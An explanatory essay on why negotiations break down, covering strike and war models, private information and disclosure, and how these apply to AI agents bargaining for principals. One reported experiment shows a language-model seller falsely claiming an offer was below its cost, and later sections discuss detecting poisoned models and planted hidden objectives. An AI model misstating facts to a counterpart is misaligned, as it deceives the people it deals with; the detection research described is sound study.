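# Commitment tactics and costly breakdown in negotiations between autonomous AI agents

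## Why a breakdown that hurts both sides needs explaining

Negotiation is how parties whose interests partly conflict settle the terms on which they will deal with each other, such as wages, borders or prices. Most negotiations end in agreement. The word "breakdown" covers those that end in a strike, a war or a lost sale, and those that reach agreement only after a delay that hurts both sides. Economists and political scientists have studied breakdown for about a century, mostly in labour disputes and wars. It has recently become a question for computer science too, because companies have begun to let AI systems bargain for them.

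The puzzle in breakdown is its cost. A small example shows why.

### A wage negotiation in numbers

Suppose a firm and a union are negotiating a 100-week contract. While the plant runs, it earns $1 million a week after all costs except labour, so the two sides have $100 million to divide between wages and profit. Without a contract, the workers can earn $0.4 million a week from temporary jobs, and the firm can earn $0.2 million a week by having its managers run the machines. These are the disagreement outcomes, meaning what each side gets while there is no agreement, or if there never is one. Over 100 weeks, they come to $40 million for the workers and $20 million for the firm.

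The workers gain from any contract that pays them more than 40, and the firm gains from any contract that costs it less than 80. The bargaining range, the set of agreements both sides prefer to the disagreement outcome, therefore runs from 40 to 80. The surplus, the total gain from agreeing, is 100 − 40 − 20 = 40.

If the workers strike for ten weeks and then settle for 0.6 a week, they collect 4 during the strike and 54 after it, for a total of 58. The firm collects 2 and then 36, for a total of 38. Together they have 96, so the strike has destroyed 4, or ten weeks' worth of surplus. If they had signed at the same wage on the first day, the workers would have had 60 and the firm 40. Any immediate contract worth between 58 and 62 to the workers would have left both sides better off than the strike did.

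Economists call this the Hicks paradox, after John Hicks, author of *The Theory of Wages* (1932). The economist John Kennan, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?*, treats it as an obstacle to any theory of strikes. If a theory could predict the ten weeks and the 0.6, the union and the firm could use it too. They could agree at once to the terms it predicts and avoid the strike, which would make the theory's prediction wrong.

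Hicks drew two curves. One shows the highest wage a firm would pay to avoid a strike of a given length, which rises as the strike gets longer. The other shows the lowest wage the union would accept to avoid the same strike, which falls. *How Asymmetrically Increasing Joint Strike Costs Need Not Lead to Fewer Strikes* (2017) sets out a version with straight lines. The union starts at a wage Wr and comes down by b for each unit of time, while the firm starts at W0 and goes up by c. The lines cross at (cWr + bW0)/(b + c). If the union starts at 70, the firm starts at 50, and delay costs them the same, they meet at 60. If delay costs the firm twice as much, they meet at about 63. Two sides that know both curves can agree on the wage where they cross without a strike.

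### The same puzzle in war

War raises the same puzzle. Governments know before they fight that war will harm them, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks what prevents them from agreeing beforehand on a settlement that both would prefer. In the paper's example, two states have $100 to divide. Either can instead start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

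In the general case, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states cA and cB, measured as shares of the prize. If both states are risk-neutral, both prefer any peaceful deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. That range is as wide as the combined cost of the war, cA + cB, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A state that dislikes risk will accept a still wider range. The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders are not risk-seeking, and that the parties can divide what they are fighting over.

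Several familiar explanations of war don't explain why states fight when a treaty would leave both sides better off. The absence of a world government explains only why nothing stops them from fighting. Each side may expect to do better from war than from the status quo, but a new treaty could give each of them more than war would.

Fearon accepts three explanations. Leaders may have private information about their strength or resolve, and an incentive to misstate it for better terms. They may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them would later have an incentive to break it. Or the thing in dispute may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can sit on. Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing, since states can usually pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share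 out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because a lottery over the throne would avoid the war if each side could trust the loser to honour the draw.

### How often strikes happen, and how long they last

Strikes are uncommon, and any explanation of them has to account for that. Cramton and Tracy (2003), in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, report that strikes occurred in 13.8% of the negotiations in one American sample and 16% of those in a Canadian one. In a separate American sample, from 1973 to 1977, strikes lasted 50 days on average, or 7.5 days when averaged over all negotiations, including those without a strike.

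In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, Cramton and Tracy (1992) had earlier studied a larger set of 5,002 American negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Only 10% led to a strike. The average strike lasted 43 days, but the median was 27 because a minority of long strikes raised the average. Another 47% of the negotiations went into a holdout, in which workers carry on under the expired contract while talks continue. Holdouts may also be expensive, because workers do only what the old rules require and customers hesitate to place orders. If holdouts count as breakdowns, more than half of these negotiations broke down.

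What does a 50-day strike waste? The answer depends a little on discounting, the practice of counting later money for less than earlier money. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 100 due in a year's time is worth about 91 today. Cramton and Tracy's 1992 model measures a dispute by the discounted fraction of the contract that it uses up,

D(t) = (1 − e^(−rt)) / (1 − e^(−rT)),

where t is the length of the dispute, T the length of the contract and r the discount rate. For 50 days out of a three-year contract, D is 5.2% at that rate, against 4.6% by the calendar, because the lost days come first. The strike destroys about a twentieth of the surplus. That is small enough for both sides to survive and large enough that one would expect them to try to avoid it.

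Current official figures include the number of stoppages but not the number of contracts that came up for renewal, so they give no comparable percentage. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026), 30 major stoppages began in the United States in 2025 and involved 306,800 workers. The yearly average since 2006 is 17.8, and the peak was 470, in 1952. Workers in the 2025 private-sector stoppages lost about eleven days each, and those in state and local government lost about three. The Bureau counts only stoppages of 1,000 workers or more. Cornell University's Labor Action Tracker, which covers stoppages of all sizes, lists 303, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025*.

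Canada's count includes much smaller disputes. The Government of Canada's *Work stoppages by jurisdiction and year* (2025) lists 168 stoppages that began in 2025, with an average length of 29.4 days, though these figures are preliminary and lack Quebec's data for the last two months. Over the past decade, the yearly average has ranged from 22.5 to 70.1 days. The Canadian minister Patty Hajdu (2025) told parliamentarians that 97% of the disputes that reach the federal mediation service end without a stoppage, but most Canadian stoppages fall under the provinces.

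### Strikes as mistakes

The oldest explanation is that someone made a mistake. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) quotes Hicks's view that the "majority of actual strikes are doubtless the result of faulty negotiation". In his model, for example, the firm might underestimate what the union will hold out for and offer 55, while the union overestimates what the firm will pay and insists on 65. They fail to agree, although 60 would have suited both.

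Excessive optimism can also rule out a deal. If both states in Fearon's example feel certain of victory, each values war at $100 − $20 = $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon adds that fully rational leaders with the same information could not both be certain of victory. If they are, at least one of them has reasoned badly or they have different information.

Explaining breakdowns as mistakes predicts very little by itself. The joint-cost theory, which Melvin Reder and George Neumann proposed in 1980 and Kennan developed separately that year, predicts that mistakes should be rarer where they cost the two sides more in total. Unions and firms bargain repeatedly and can write protocols for the matters most likely to cause trouble. Writing protocols takes time and money, so they write them for the disputes that would hurt most.

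Of the studies listed in *How Asymmetrically Increasing Joint Strike Costs Need Not Lead to Fewer Strikes*, four strongly support the theory, including one by Reder and Neumann themselves, one supports it moderately, and three do not support it. Economists also disagree about what the theory predicts over the business cycle. Hicks observed that a strike costs an employer far more when trade is good, which suggests fewer strikes in a boom. But strikers also find temporary work more easily then, so a strike costs them less. Chun and colleagues take the theory to predict more strikes in good times. Other economists take it to predict fewer, and count this as a failure because most studies find fewer strikes when unemployment is high.

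The 2017 paper tries to explain the mixed results by treating the dispute as a game of chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way. If only the union's costs rise, the union gives way more often. But a firm that expects this has more reason to hold out, and in the paper's simulations the probability of a strike first rises, to about 4%, and then falls. So the theory's prediction can fail even when neither side behaves oddly. The theory also becomes harder to test, because higher costs may go with either more or fewer strikes.

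Even a clear confirmation would not prove that strikes are mistakes. In the model in Cramton and Tracy's 2003 survey, nobody makes mistakes, but the union does not know how profitable the firm is. A one-off cost of starting a dispute, equal to 1% of what is at stake, still halves the predicted number of disputes. I think Chun and colleagues are right to keep mistakes as a possible explanation while warning that an observer can hardly tell them apart from the effects of private information.

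The rival approach is to show that breakdown can happen even when everyone reasons well. To do this, theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that are each the best reply to the others, so that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Suppose the union and the firm in the wage example each make one final demand, the union for 90 and the firm for 70. They get no contract, but neither can do better by giving in to the other's demand. The firm would be left with 10, which is less than its disagreement outcome of 20, and the union would be left with 30, which is less than its disagreement outcome of 40.

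The difference between the two approaches matters in practice for machines. Software that calculates well should make fewer blunders, so if strikes are blunders, handing negotiations to such software should make breakdown rarer. But better calculation is no reason to expect fewer breakdowns if breakdown is an equilibrium.

### AI agents that negotiate and bind themselves

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. A negotiating agent reads the other side's messages, makes offers and, if authorised, closes the deal for the person or organisation it represents, called its principal. Walmart, for example, has used a chatbot from Pactum to bargain with suppliers' human representatives over discounts and payment terms. The harder cases arise when both sides use AI agents.

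Such an agent may be able to make binding commitments, which people do badly. A binding commitment is a restriction on one's own future conduct that one cannot undo and that others can verify. A union leader who swears never to accept less than 65 can usually find a way to justify accepting 60. An agent has at least three ways to make such a commitment binding.

An AI agent can show the other side its code. If the code rejects every offer below 65, the other side can see this for itself, provided it can also check that this code is doing the negotiating and that no one can replace it partway through.

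An agent can hand the negotiation to a simpler successor that accepts 65 or more, refuses everything else and cannot reconsider. The original agent may later regret these instructions, but by then it is no longer negotiating. The commitment is weaker if the principal can still switch the successor off.

The agent can also use an escrow or a contract, placing money with a third party who keeps it if the agent settles for less than 65. If the workers' disagreement outcome is 40, a deposit of 10 still leaves them better off accepting 55 than getting no deal, since they would keep 45. A deposit of more than 25 makes every offer below 65 worse for them than no deal. The third party must also refuse to return the money even if both sides ask for it.

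A commitment of this kind can win its maker a larger share, but it can also make the negotiation break down. If the firm's agent has meanwhile bound itself to keep at least 50, the two demands add up to 115. Commitment to a demand is one of four explanations of breakdown to test against strike records and laboratory bargaining. The others are private information, the need for someone absent to ratify the deal, and the pursuit of a reputation for toughness. The next question is which of these explanations still hold when the negotiators are machines that can prove facts about themselves and bind themselves to a demand.

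## Private information as a cause of strikes

The best-developed answer to the Hicks paradox is that the union or the firm lacks information that the strike will reveal. Economists call this private information. It must matter to the bargain, only one side can know it, and that side must stand to gain by misstating it. The other side must also have no easy way to check it.

*The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994) gives an example from New York City, where officials told the municipal unions in 1990 that money was short. One union leader replied that the city had forecast a deficit every year under Mayor Koch and had ended every year with a surplus. The officials may have been telling the truth this time, but their claim proved nothing because they would have said the same thing if the city had been rich.

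Private information is different from honest disagreement, in which two accountants read the same order book and forecast different profits although neither is hiding anything. It is also different from over-optimism, which is a mistake. The standard models of private information leave out both. They assume that the union knows the correct odds that a firm of this kind is rich or poor, but not which one it faces. Proof of the firm's profits would end a dispute over private information, but it would not settle a disagreement between people who have already seen the same evidence.

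### What no bargaining procedure can do

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that in some situations no bargaining procedure can solve this problem. Their theorem concerns a seller and a buyer who each know what an item is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to the other. The ranges of their possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale makes sense. Under these conditions, no procedure guarantees a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises it or someone forces the parties to take part.

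Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best possible procedure, a sale happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. Of the sales that would have benefited both sides, 44% fall through. Most of these would have produced little gain, so the loss is about 16% of the possible surplus.

The theorem is often cited to explain strikes, but it does not cover the simplest wage negotiation. If only the firm has private information, and both sides know that some contract would benefit them both, a procedure without losses exists, because the union can ask for a wage low enough that even the poorest firm would pay it. Strikes happen in this case because the union wants a higher wage from richer firms.

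### Screening, signalling and attrition

In one economic model of wage bargaining, called screening, the union starts with a high demand and then lowers it to sort rich firms from poor ones. Suppose the workers' labour over a whole contract is worth between 0 and 1 to the firm, with every value equally likely, and only the firm knows the value. The workers earn nothing during a strike. The union can make two demands. If the firm rejects the first, a strike uses up half the contract before the second.

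The union's best plan is to demand a wage of 0.45 first and then lower the demand to 0.30. A firm to which the labour is worth more than 0.6 pays 0.45 at once, because it would lose half its output by waiting for the lower wage. A firm at exactly 0.6 keeps 0.15 either way, since it can take 0.6 − 0.45 now or half of (0.6 − 0.30) later. Firms between 0.3 and 0.6 wait through the strike and then sign, and those below 0.3 never sign. This works because a strike costs a firm more when the labour is worth more to it.

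In a signalling model, the firm chooses how long to wait before making an offer. It shows that its profits are low by enduring a delay that a more profitable firm would find too expensive, so the union finds its offer credible. Cramton and Tracy take a real example from *Final Offer*, a documentary about the 1984 negotiations between General Motors Canada and the United Auto Workers. On the fifth day of the strike, a union leader said that after a month he might believe the company had nothing more to give, but not after five days.

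In a war of attrition, each side insists on its own terms until one gives up, and each hides its cost of waiting. Suppose each side knows how many days of striking would cost it as much as the prize is worth, but knows only that the other side's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each day, it weighs the cost of one more day against the chance that the other will give up that day. If both reason this way, a side whose number is 20 gives up after about two days, one whose number is 50 after 19 days, and one whose number is 80 after 81 days. The last may spend slightly more than the prize is worth, because it can't recover what it has already spent and its opponent might still give up the next day.

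The attrition model resembles how people usually imagine a strike, but it fits wage disputes poorly because the two sides can always compromise on a wage. It suits disputes with only two possible outcomes, such as whether the firm will recognise the union. Chun and colleagues mention work by David Card and Craig Olson suggesting that American strikes of the late nineteenth century were mostly of this kind. The model also has infinitely many equilibria, including ones in which one side always gives up immediately, and it does not determine which one the parties will play. Similar reasoning applies when one side suspects that the other will never give way, which makes a reputation for toughness valuable.

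### A strike worked out in full

One can solve the signalling model in Cramton and Tracy's 1992 paper by hand in a simple case. As before, the labour is worth v to the firm, where v is between 0 and 1 and only the firm knows it. During a strike the firm produces nothing and the workers earn nothing.

If the union knew v, the two sides would settle at once on a wage of v/2. This follows from Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 result that two equally patient bargainers who take turns making offers, with little time between offers, divide the surplus equally.

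Since the union does not know v, it picks a cutoff m and demands m/2, which is the wage it would get from a firm with v = m. Any firm with a higher v accepts. A firm with a lower v refuses, waits until a fraction (m − v)/m of the contract has gone by, and then offers v/2. The union accepts, because only a firm with that v would have waited exactly that long. (The fraction is the discounted measure D from the previous section.)

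That leaves the union's choice of m. With probability 1 − m, the firm accepts and the union gets m/2. Otherwise the union gets v/2 for the part of the contract that remains, which is v/m. Averaged over all the possible values of v, its payoff is

½ [m(1 − m) + m²/3] = ½ [m − (2/3)m²].

This is largest at m = 0.75. The union therefore demands 0.375, and three quarters of negotiations end in a dispute.

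A firm with v = 0.3 waits for 60% of the contract and then pays 0.15, so it keeps 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.060. If it pretended to be poorer, with v = 0.2, it would pay only 0.10 but would have to wait for 73% of the contract, and it would keep 0.053. If it settled sooner, as a firm with v = 0.4 would, it would pay 0.20 and again keep 0.053. The firm does best by waiting for the time that matches its real profits, so the union can trust the delay as a sign of those profits.

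On average, the union ends up with 37.5% of the surplus and the firm with about 44%. The remaining 19% is lost in strikes.

Now let v lie between 1 and 2. The union's uncertainty is the same in absolute terms but smaller relative to what is at stake. The best cutoff is about 1.6, and both the delays and the losses shrink. The table adds a third case, with values between 0.93 and 1.07, which Cramton and Tracy chose in order to match American data.

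| Possible values of v | Union's opening demand | Negotiations with a dispute | Average delay in a dispute, as a share of the contract | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.375 | 75% | 50% | 19% |
| 1 to 2 | 0.80 | 60% | 19% | 9% |
| 0.93 to 1.07 | 0.50 | 52% | 4% | 2% |

Better information makes disputes much shorter, but not much rarer. In this model, at least half of negotiations always involve a dispute. To see why, suppose the union raises its demand by 1%. It gets 1% more from each firm that accepts and about 1% less from each firm that refuses, since those firms now wait longer before they settle. If all the possible firms are worth nearly the same, the gain and the loss balance when half of them accept.

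The union could avoid strikes altogether by demanding a wage of 0.5, which every firm with a value between 1 and 2 would accept at once. It risks a strike by demanding 0.80 because that demand gets it 0.64 on average, even after allowing for strikes. This is an average gain of 0.14 for the union, but it reduces the two sides' combined payoff by 0.13.

### Holdouts and the cost of starting a strike

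Cramton and Tracy argue that a strike rate of 10% is compatible with a theory in which at least half of all negotiations end in a dispute, because most disputes are holdouts. Including holdouts brings the share of negotiations with a dispute in their American sample to 57%.

In the full model, the union first chooses whether to threaten a strike or a holdout. In a strike, the workers live on temporary jobs or benefits. In a holdout, they keep earning the old wage and slow production by sticking to the old rules. The union prefers a holdout unless the old wage is low enough to make a strike worth its extra cost. Cramton and Tracy assume that a strike cuts the value of production by 25% and a holdout by 6%. They put the workers' income during a strike at 0.35, on a scale where their labour is worth 1 on average. With these figures, the union strikes only if the old wage is below about 0.44.

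In the model, holdouts and strikes last equally long, even if a strike costs 100 times as much per day. Waiting is weaker evidence that a firm is poor when the firm loses less each day, but the union also has less power to raise wages because it can do less damage. If a dispute is 100 times as damaging, each day of waiting costs the firm 100 times as much but also lowers the eventual wage by 100 times as much, so the firm's best time to settle is the same. In the data, the median holdout lasted 32 days and the median strike 27.

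This result conflicts with the joint-cost theory, under which the two sides avoid expensive disputes. Cramton and Tracy object that the theory counts the costs of a dispute but assumes that the benefits stay fixed, even though the firm's benefit, a lower wage, grows with the costs.

When v ranges from 0.93 to 1.07, 52% of negotiations in the model lead to disputes, which last about 32 days. The real figures are 57% and 37 days. The match in length is impressive because Cramton and Tracy adjusted only the range of v to get it. The match in frequency is less impressive because the model cannot produce a figure below 50%, so it fails for American utilities, where only 43% of negotiations led to a dispute.

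A one-off cost of starting a dispute, such as lost customers or the trouble of shifting production elsewhere, solves this problem. An immediate settlement avoids that cost, so the union has a reason to demand less. Cramton and Tracy's figure from the previous section, that a 1% cost halves disputes, holds only if the union already knows roughly what the firm is worth. In the example with values from 0 to 1, the same 1% would lower the cutoff only from 0.75 to 0.74. Not every dispute can have such a cost, because the model would then predict far fewer holdouts than there are. It is more likely that strikes have a substantial starting cost and holdouts have almost none.

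The theory of holdouts predicts that strike rates vary from year to year mainly because unions switch between the two threats. The data fit this prediction: between 1971 and 1989, the yearly strike rate in the American sample ranged from 4% to 16%, and changes in the total number of disputes explain at most 14% of that variation.

### If the union can lower its demand at any time

Ronald Coase identified a weakness of screening in 1972, in a paper about a monopolist who sells durable goods. Buyers who expect the price to fall tomorrow won't pay much today. Similarly, even a rich firm will refuse this week's demand if it expects the union to lower it next week. The faster the demands follow one another, the less the union can ask for. In 1986, Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved what economists call the Coase property, which is that as the time between offers approaches zero,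 the opening demand falls to what the poorest firm would pay and the delay disappears.

The more often the union can make a new demand, the lower its opening demand and the sooner the firm settles. Suppose the two sides are bargaining over a permanent agreement worth v to the firm, where v is between 0 and 1, and delay costs them only interest, at 10% a year. If the union can make one demand a year, it opens at 0.24, and a firm with v = 0.3 settles after four years. With monthly demands, the union opens at 0.08 and the same firm settles after thirteen months. With daily demands, the union opens at less than 0.02 and the firm settles after 73 days. If software made a new demand every second, the firm would settle in about six hours.

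Oliver Hart replied in 1989 that bargainers leave time between offers because making an offer is costly. He also assumed that a strike does little damage until it reaches a "crunch point", after which the damage rises sharply. For example, a firm that can sell from its stock of finished goods for some weeks has little reason to settle early. Under these assumptions, even short gaps between offers can produce long strikes.

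Signalling models avoid the Coase property in another way. They let each side take as long as it likes to answer an offer, and the other side cannot improve its offer while it waits. Cramton and Tracy concede that this builds a commitment into the model. If the firm refuses the opening demand, the union would like to lower that demand the next morning, but the rules don't allow it.

Their defence is a result by Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere that, when offers follow quickly, the bargainers can reach nearly the same outcome without the special rule, as long as the firm's behaviour can depend on the union's past actions. If the firm would take one early concession as a sign of many more and hold out for them, the union has good reason not to make it. The Coase property holds only if the firm ignores such history. So whether private information can cause a long strike depends partly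 on whether the union can keep itself from conceding. Fast software would not necessarily end strikes, because an agent that can make a demand every second may also be able to commit to making no new demand for a month.

Strike length has also been hard to explain with signalling models. According to Chun and colleagues, John Kennan and Robert Wilson showed in their 1993 survey that these models produce strikes of realistic length only if the union discounts the future at an implausibly high rate. Cramton and Tracy's model requires a discount rate of only 10% a year, because a dispute uses up part of a contract with a fixed end date, and both sides lose that part for good.

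### Why not open the books?

A poor firm could apparently prove that it is poor more cheaply by showing the union its accounts than by enduring a strike. Once the poorest firms do this, a firm that keeps its books closed reveals that it is not among the poorest. The next poorest firms then have a reason to open theirs, and so on, until the union takes any refusal to open the books as a sign of wealth. Firms then have no private information left for a strike to reveal.

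Chun and colleagues discuss this objection and the reply that accounts record accounting profit, whereas the union needs to know economic profit. Economic profit also depends on what the firm could earn by using its money and equipment in other ways. But the researchers doubt that what remains hidden is enough to cause strikes, because a union can piece together what its members see every day on the shop floor, though a single worker may know little about the firm's finances.

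The Cramton–Tracy model requires only a little private information, though. When the model is matched to the American data, the union already knows the value of the contract to within 7%. That value depends on almost three years of future orders, prices and breakdowns, and last year's accounts could hardly forecast it that closely. The firm's managers may have a better forecast, but an auditor cannot certify what is in their plans and their heads. Opening the books should therefore prevent the longest disputes but leave many of the shorter ones. This argument would be much weaker if the other side could inspect a negotiator's forecasts, as may be possible with an AI agent.

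### Share prices as a measure of uncertainty

Testing the theory requires a measure of what a union does not know, which no official statistic records. In *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, Tracy (1986) used share prices. When a firm's share price swings widely, investors are finding its profits hard to predict, and Tracy assumed that the union is too. He studied the major American manufacturing contracts negotiated between 1973 and 1977, each covering at least 1,000 workers.

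He also separated the swings that follow the whole stock market from those specific to the firm. Managers probably cannot forecast the national economy better than a union can, so the union would learn nothing about it from a strike. But managers do know more about their own firm, so if strikes reveal private information, the firm-specific swings should matter more.

Tracy found that firms whose share prices were one standard deviation more volatile were nearly three percentage points more likely to have a strike, and their strikes lasted about eight days longer, against an average of 50. Volatility specific to the firm had more than twice the effect of market volatility on the chance of a strike, and only firm-specific volatility was associated with longer strikes. When Tracy compared firms within the same industry, the effect on the chance of a strike fell from 2.5 percentage points to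 1.8.

This is the best evidence for the theory, but it does not rule out the older explanation. When a firm is hard to value, a union and a manager also have more room to disagree honestly or to be too optimistic, each in its own favor. The result is therefore stronger evidence that uncertainty leads to strikes than that private information does.

The link between volatility and disputes also did not last. Cramton and Tracy repeated the exercise with 1,212 negotiations from 1970 to 1989, counting holdouts as well as strikes. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility was associated with a dispute rate 4.0 points higher from 1970 to 1981, but 2.9 points lower from 1982 to 1989. The first estimate is twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the second is only 1.2 times its standard error. For the whole period, the dispute rate was 1.5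 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The number of workers under the contract was a much better predictor, since an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a dispute rate about 28 points higher.

To explain what changed after 1981, Cramton and Tracy suggest that firms became more willing to replace strikers after President Reagan dismissed the striking air-traffic controllers in August of that year. In their model, however, the threat of replacement should turn strikes into holdouts without breaking the link between uncertainty and disputes, because a holdout reveals the firm's profits just as well as a strike does.

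The suggestion explains another result better. Before 1982, disputes were more likely to become strikes when inflation had reduced the real value of the old wage, as the model predicts, but afterwards the relationship reversed. In the 1980s, a falling real wage may have signaled that the firm was demanding concessions and was ready to bring in replacements, which would have made a strike riskier for the union.

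Data from Japan fit the theory no better. Cramton and Tracy summarise a study by Fumio Ohtake and Tracy of disputes by industry from 1970 to 1990. Disputes were more common when the whole economy was uncertain and less common when the uncertainty was specific to the industry, which is nearly the opposite of what Tracy had found in America. The Japanese study is less informative than the American ones, though, because industry averages are a cruder measure than the records of single firms.

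### Do longer strikes end in lower wages?

If firms endure strikes to prove that they are poor, longer strikes should end in lower wages. In 1989, Sheena McConnell found that wages in American contracts were about 3% lower for every 100 days of strike. The Cramton–Tracy model gives the same figure, but in their 1994 paper Cramton and Tracy chose the value of workers' income during a strike to produce this figure, so the match does not test the model.

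Card (1988), in *Strikes and Wages*, found no such pattern in Canada. He studied 2,258 manufacturing contracts that 299 firm-union pairs signed between 1964 and 1985. He looked at how each pair's wages changed from one contract to the next, to avoid comparing rich industries with poor ones. Neither the occurrence of a strike nor its length had a clear effect on wages. Strikes of 45 to 89 days went with wages 0.7% higher, whereas the theory predicts lower wages, though the standard error was 0.4 percentage points.

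Card's result is weaker evidence than it seems. He calculated the expected effect in a model of this type where 15% of negotiations end in a strike, and found that the wage after the longest possible strike is only about 1% below the wage without one. His estimates generally cannot rule out a difference that small.

A finding that wages rise with the length of a strike would also be consistent with the theory. If the union has the private information, such as how much its members can earn elsewhere, a long strike shows that the union is strong, and wages rise with the length of the strike. Wages can also rise this way when only the firm has private information, if the union's position improves as the strike goes on, for instance because the firm is running out of stock.

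A union's strength may also hide a real tendency for longer strikes to end in lower wages, because whatever makes the union strong, such as plentiful jobs nearby, may both lengthen the strike and raise the wage. Sergi Jiménez-Martín, with Spanish data, and Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, with Canadian data, found no clear slope by ordinary regression. When they used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in strike length that come from outside factors, longer strikes did go with lower wages. This suggests that Card's method may have missed an effect in Canada, but it gives the theory only weak support, since the theory can accommodate a slope in either direction.

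Two of Card's other findings are harder to reconcile with private information as the cause of strikes. When the prices of an industry's products rose, its workers won higher wages and also struck more often. In a model where only the firm knows its profits, better business should raise wages but make strikes rarer, because a strike would lose more. And if workers had walked out during one contract, the chance of a strike over the next was about 16 percentage points higher. Bad relations between the workers and the firm would explain that, but private information about profits doesn't obviously explain it. Private information probably caused many American disputes in the 1970s, when uncertainty about a firm was associated with strikes there, but the evidence from later years and other countries is too weak to show that it is the general explanation.

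## Whether AI agents can prove what they know

Private information can cause a strike only while the union can't easily check what the firm tells it. AI agents may be able to check each other's claims easily, because one agent can show another its files, its instructions and even its code. So there is reason to hope that private information will stop causing breakdown when AI agents negotiate.

Language models that can't prove anything do lose deals this way. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had a GPT-5.1 buyer bargain with a Claude Sonnet 5 seller over an item that cost the seller 22.40 and was worth 26.60 to the buyer. Each model knew only its own figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.60 in its private notes. The buyer couldn't check the claim and raised its offer to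 26. The seller refused again, and the talks ended without a deal. At 26, the seller would have gained 3.60 and the buyer 0.60.

### The unravelling argument

The claim that proof would prevent such failures has four steps:

1. An agent can prove the facts that matter to the bargain.
2. An agent whose facts help its case will prove them.
3. The other side will assume the worst about an agent that stays silent, so silence hides nothing.
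4. Once both sides know everything, they have nothing left to fight about.

The middle steps generalize the argument that poor firms would open their books to the union. Economists call this argument unravelling, and Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published a version of it in 1981. A game in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) shows how it works. A sender draws a whole number from 1 to 5 and can show or hide it, but can't misstate it. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one.

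Suppose all five numbers are equally likely. If every sender hid the number, the receiver would guess the average, 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show it. The receiver would then take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a sender with a 3 would show it too. Then a sender with a 2 would also show it, and only a 1 would stay hidden.

When 324 people played the game for 45 rounds, about 95% of those with a 4 or a 5 showed their number, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 worked because receivers guessed too high when they saw no number. Play reached the predicted outcome only when people switched roles at random and learned the true number after every round. Developers can give software this practice cheaply, so receivers who guess too high should be less of a problem among AI agents than among people.

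Unravelling also requires the receiver to know that the sender has proof. In 1985, Ronald Dye studied what happens when the receiver doesn't know this. Suppose half of all senders have no proof, and the receiver can't tell which half. The receiver's best guess after silence is then about 2.6, so a sender who can prove a 2 does better by staying silent.

### Facts that an agent cannot prove

AI agents are likely to face Dye's problem, because an agent can prove only what it holds. A firm's agent may have the signed accounts and the order book but know nothing about a plan to close the plant that the directors have discussed only in person. If the union's agent asks about closure and gets no answer, it can't tell whether the firm's agent is hiding the plan or doesn't know about it.

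A principal may even prefer that its agent not have certain information. Jin and colleagues mention a 1985 paper by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite in which sellers avoid testing their products so that nobody can demand the results. A firm could keep its forecasts out of its agent's files for the same reason.

Forecasts are most of what remains private in Cramton and Tracy's model of American strikes, and an auditor can't certify them. But if software made the forecast from recorded data, the union's agent could run the same software on the same data and get the same number.

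Proving what a principal would accept is harder. An agent's instructions usually state its limit, and the agent could show them to the other side. But a union willing to take 60 could write 65 into the instructions, then step in at the last moment and accept less. If the union has no way to step in, the 65 is a commitment rather than a bluff, and such a commitment can cause a breakdown even when both sides know all the facts.

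An agent may also have preferences from its training, such as a reluctance to walk away from a deal. These are spread over the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read the weights of small language models as plain text, without running them. In all ten runs it picked out a model that the researchers had poisoned during training, but it picked out one that they had poisoned through later fine-tuning in only seven. Claude Opus 5.5 did a similar exercise with small image-recognition networks in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026). It found real structure, but several of its claims failed when the researchers checked them against the weights.

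Other methods examine a model's internal activity while it runs. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) provides controlled evidence for one of these methods, covering three hidden objectives that the researchers had planted themselves. A planted objective is much easier to detect than a large model's willingness to hold out for another week. For now, handing over its weights would not let an agent prove how stubborn it is.

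### Disclosure that the other side exploits

Whether a firm gains by proving its profits depends on what the union can do with the proof. In the signalling example from the previous section, a firm to which the labour is worth 0.3 keeps only 0.060 after a long dispute. If it could prove the 0.3, the two sides would split that value equally at once and the firm would keep 0.15, so it would willingly open its books.

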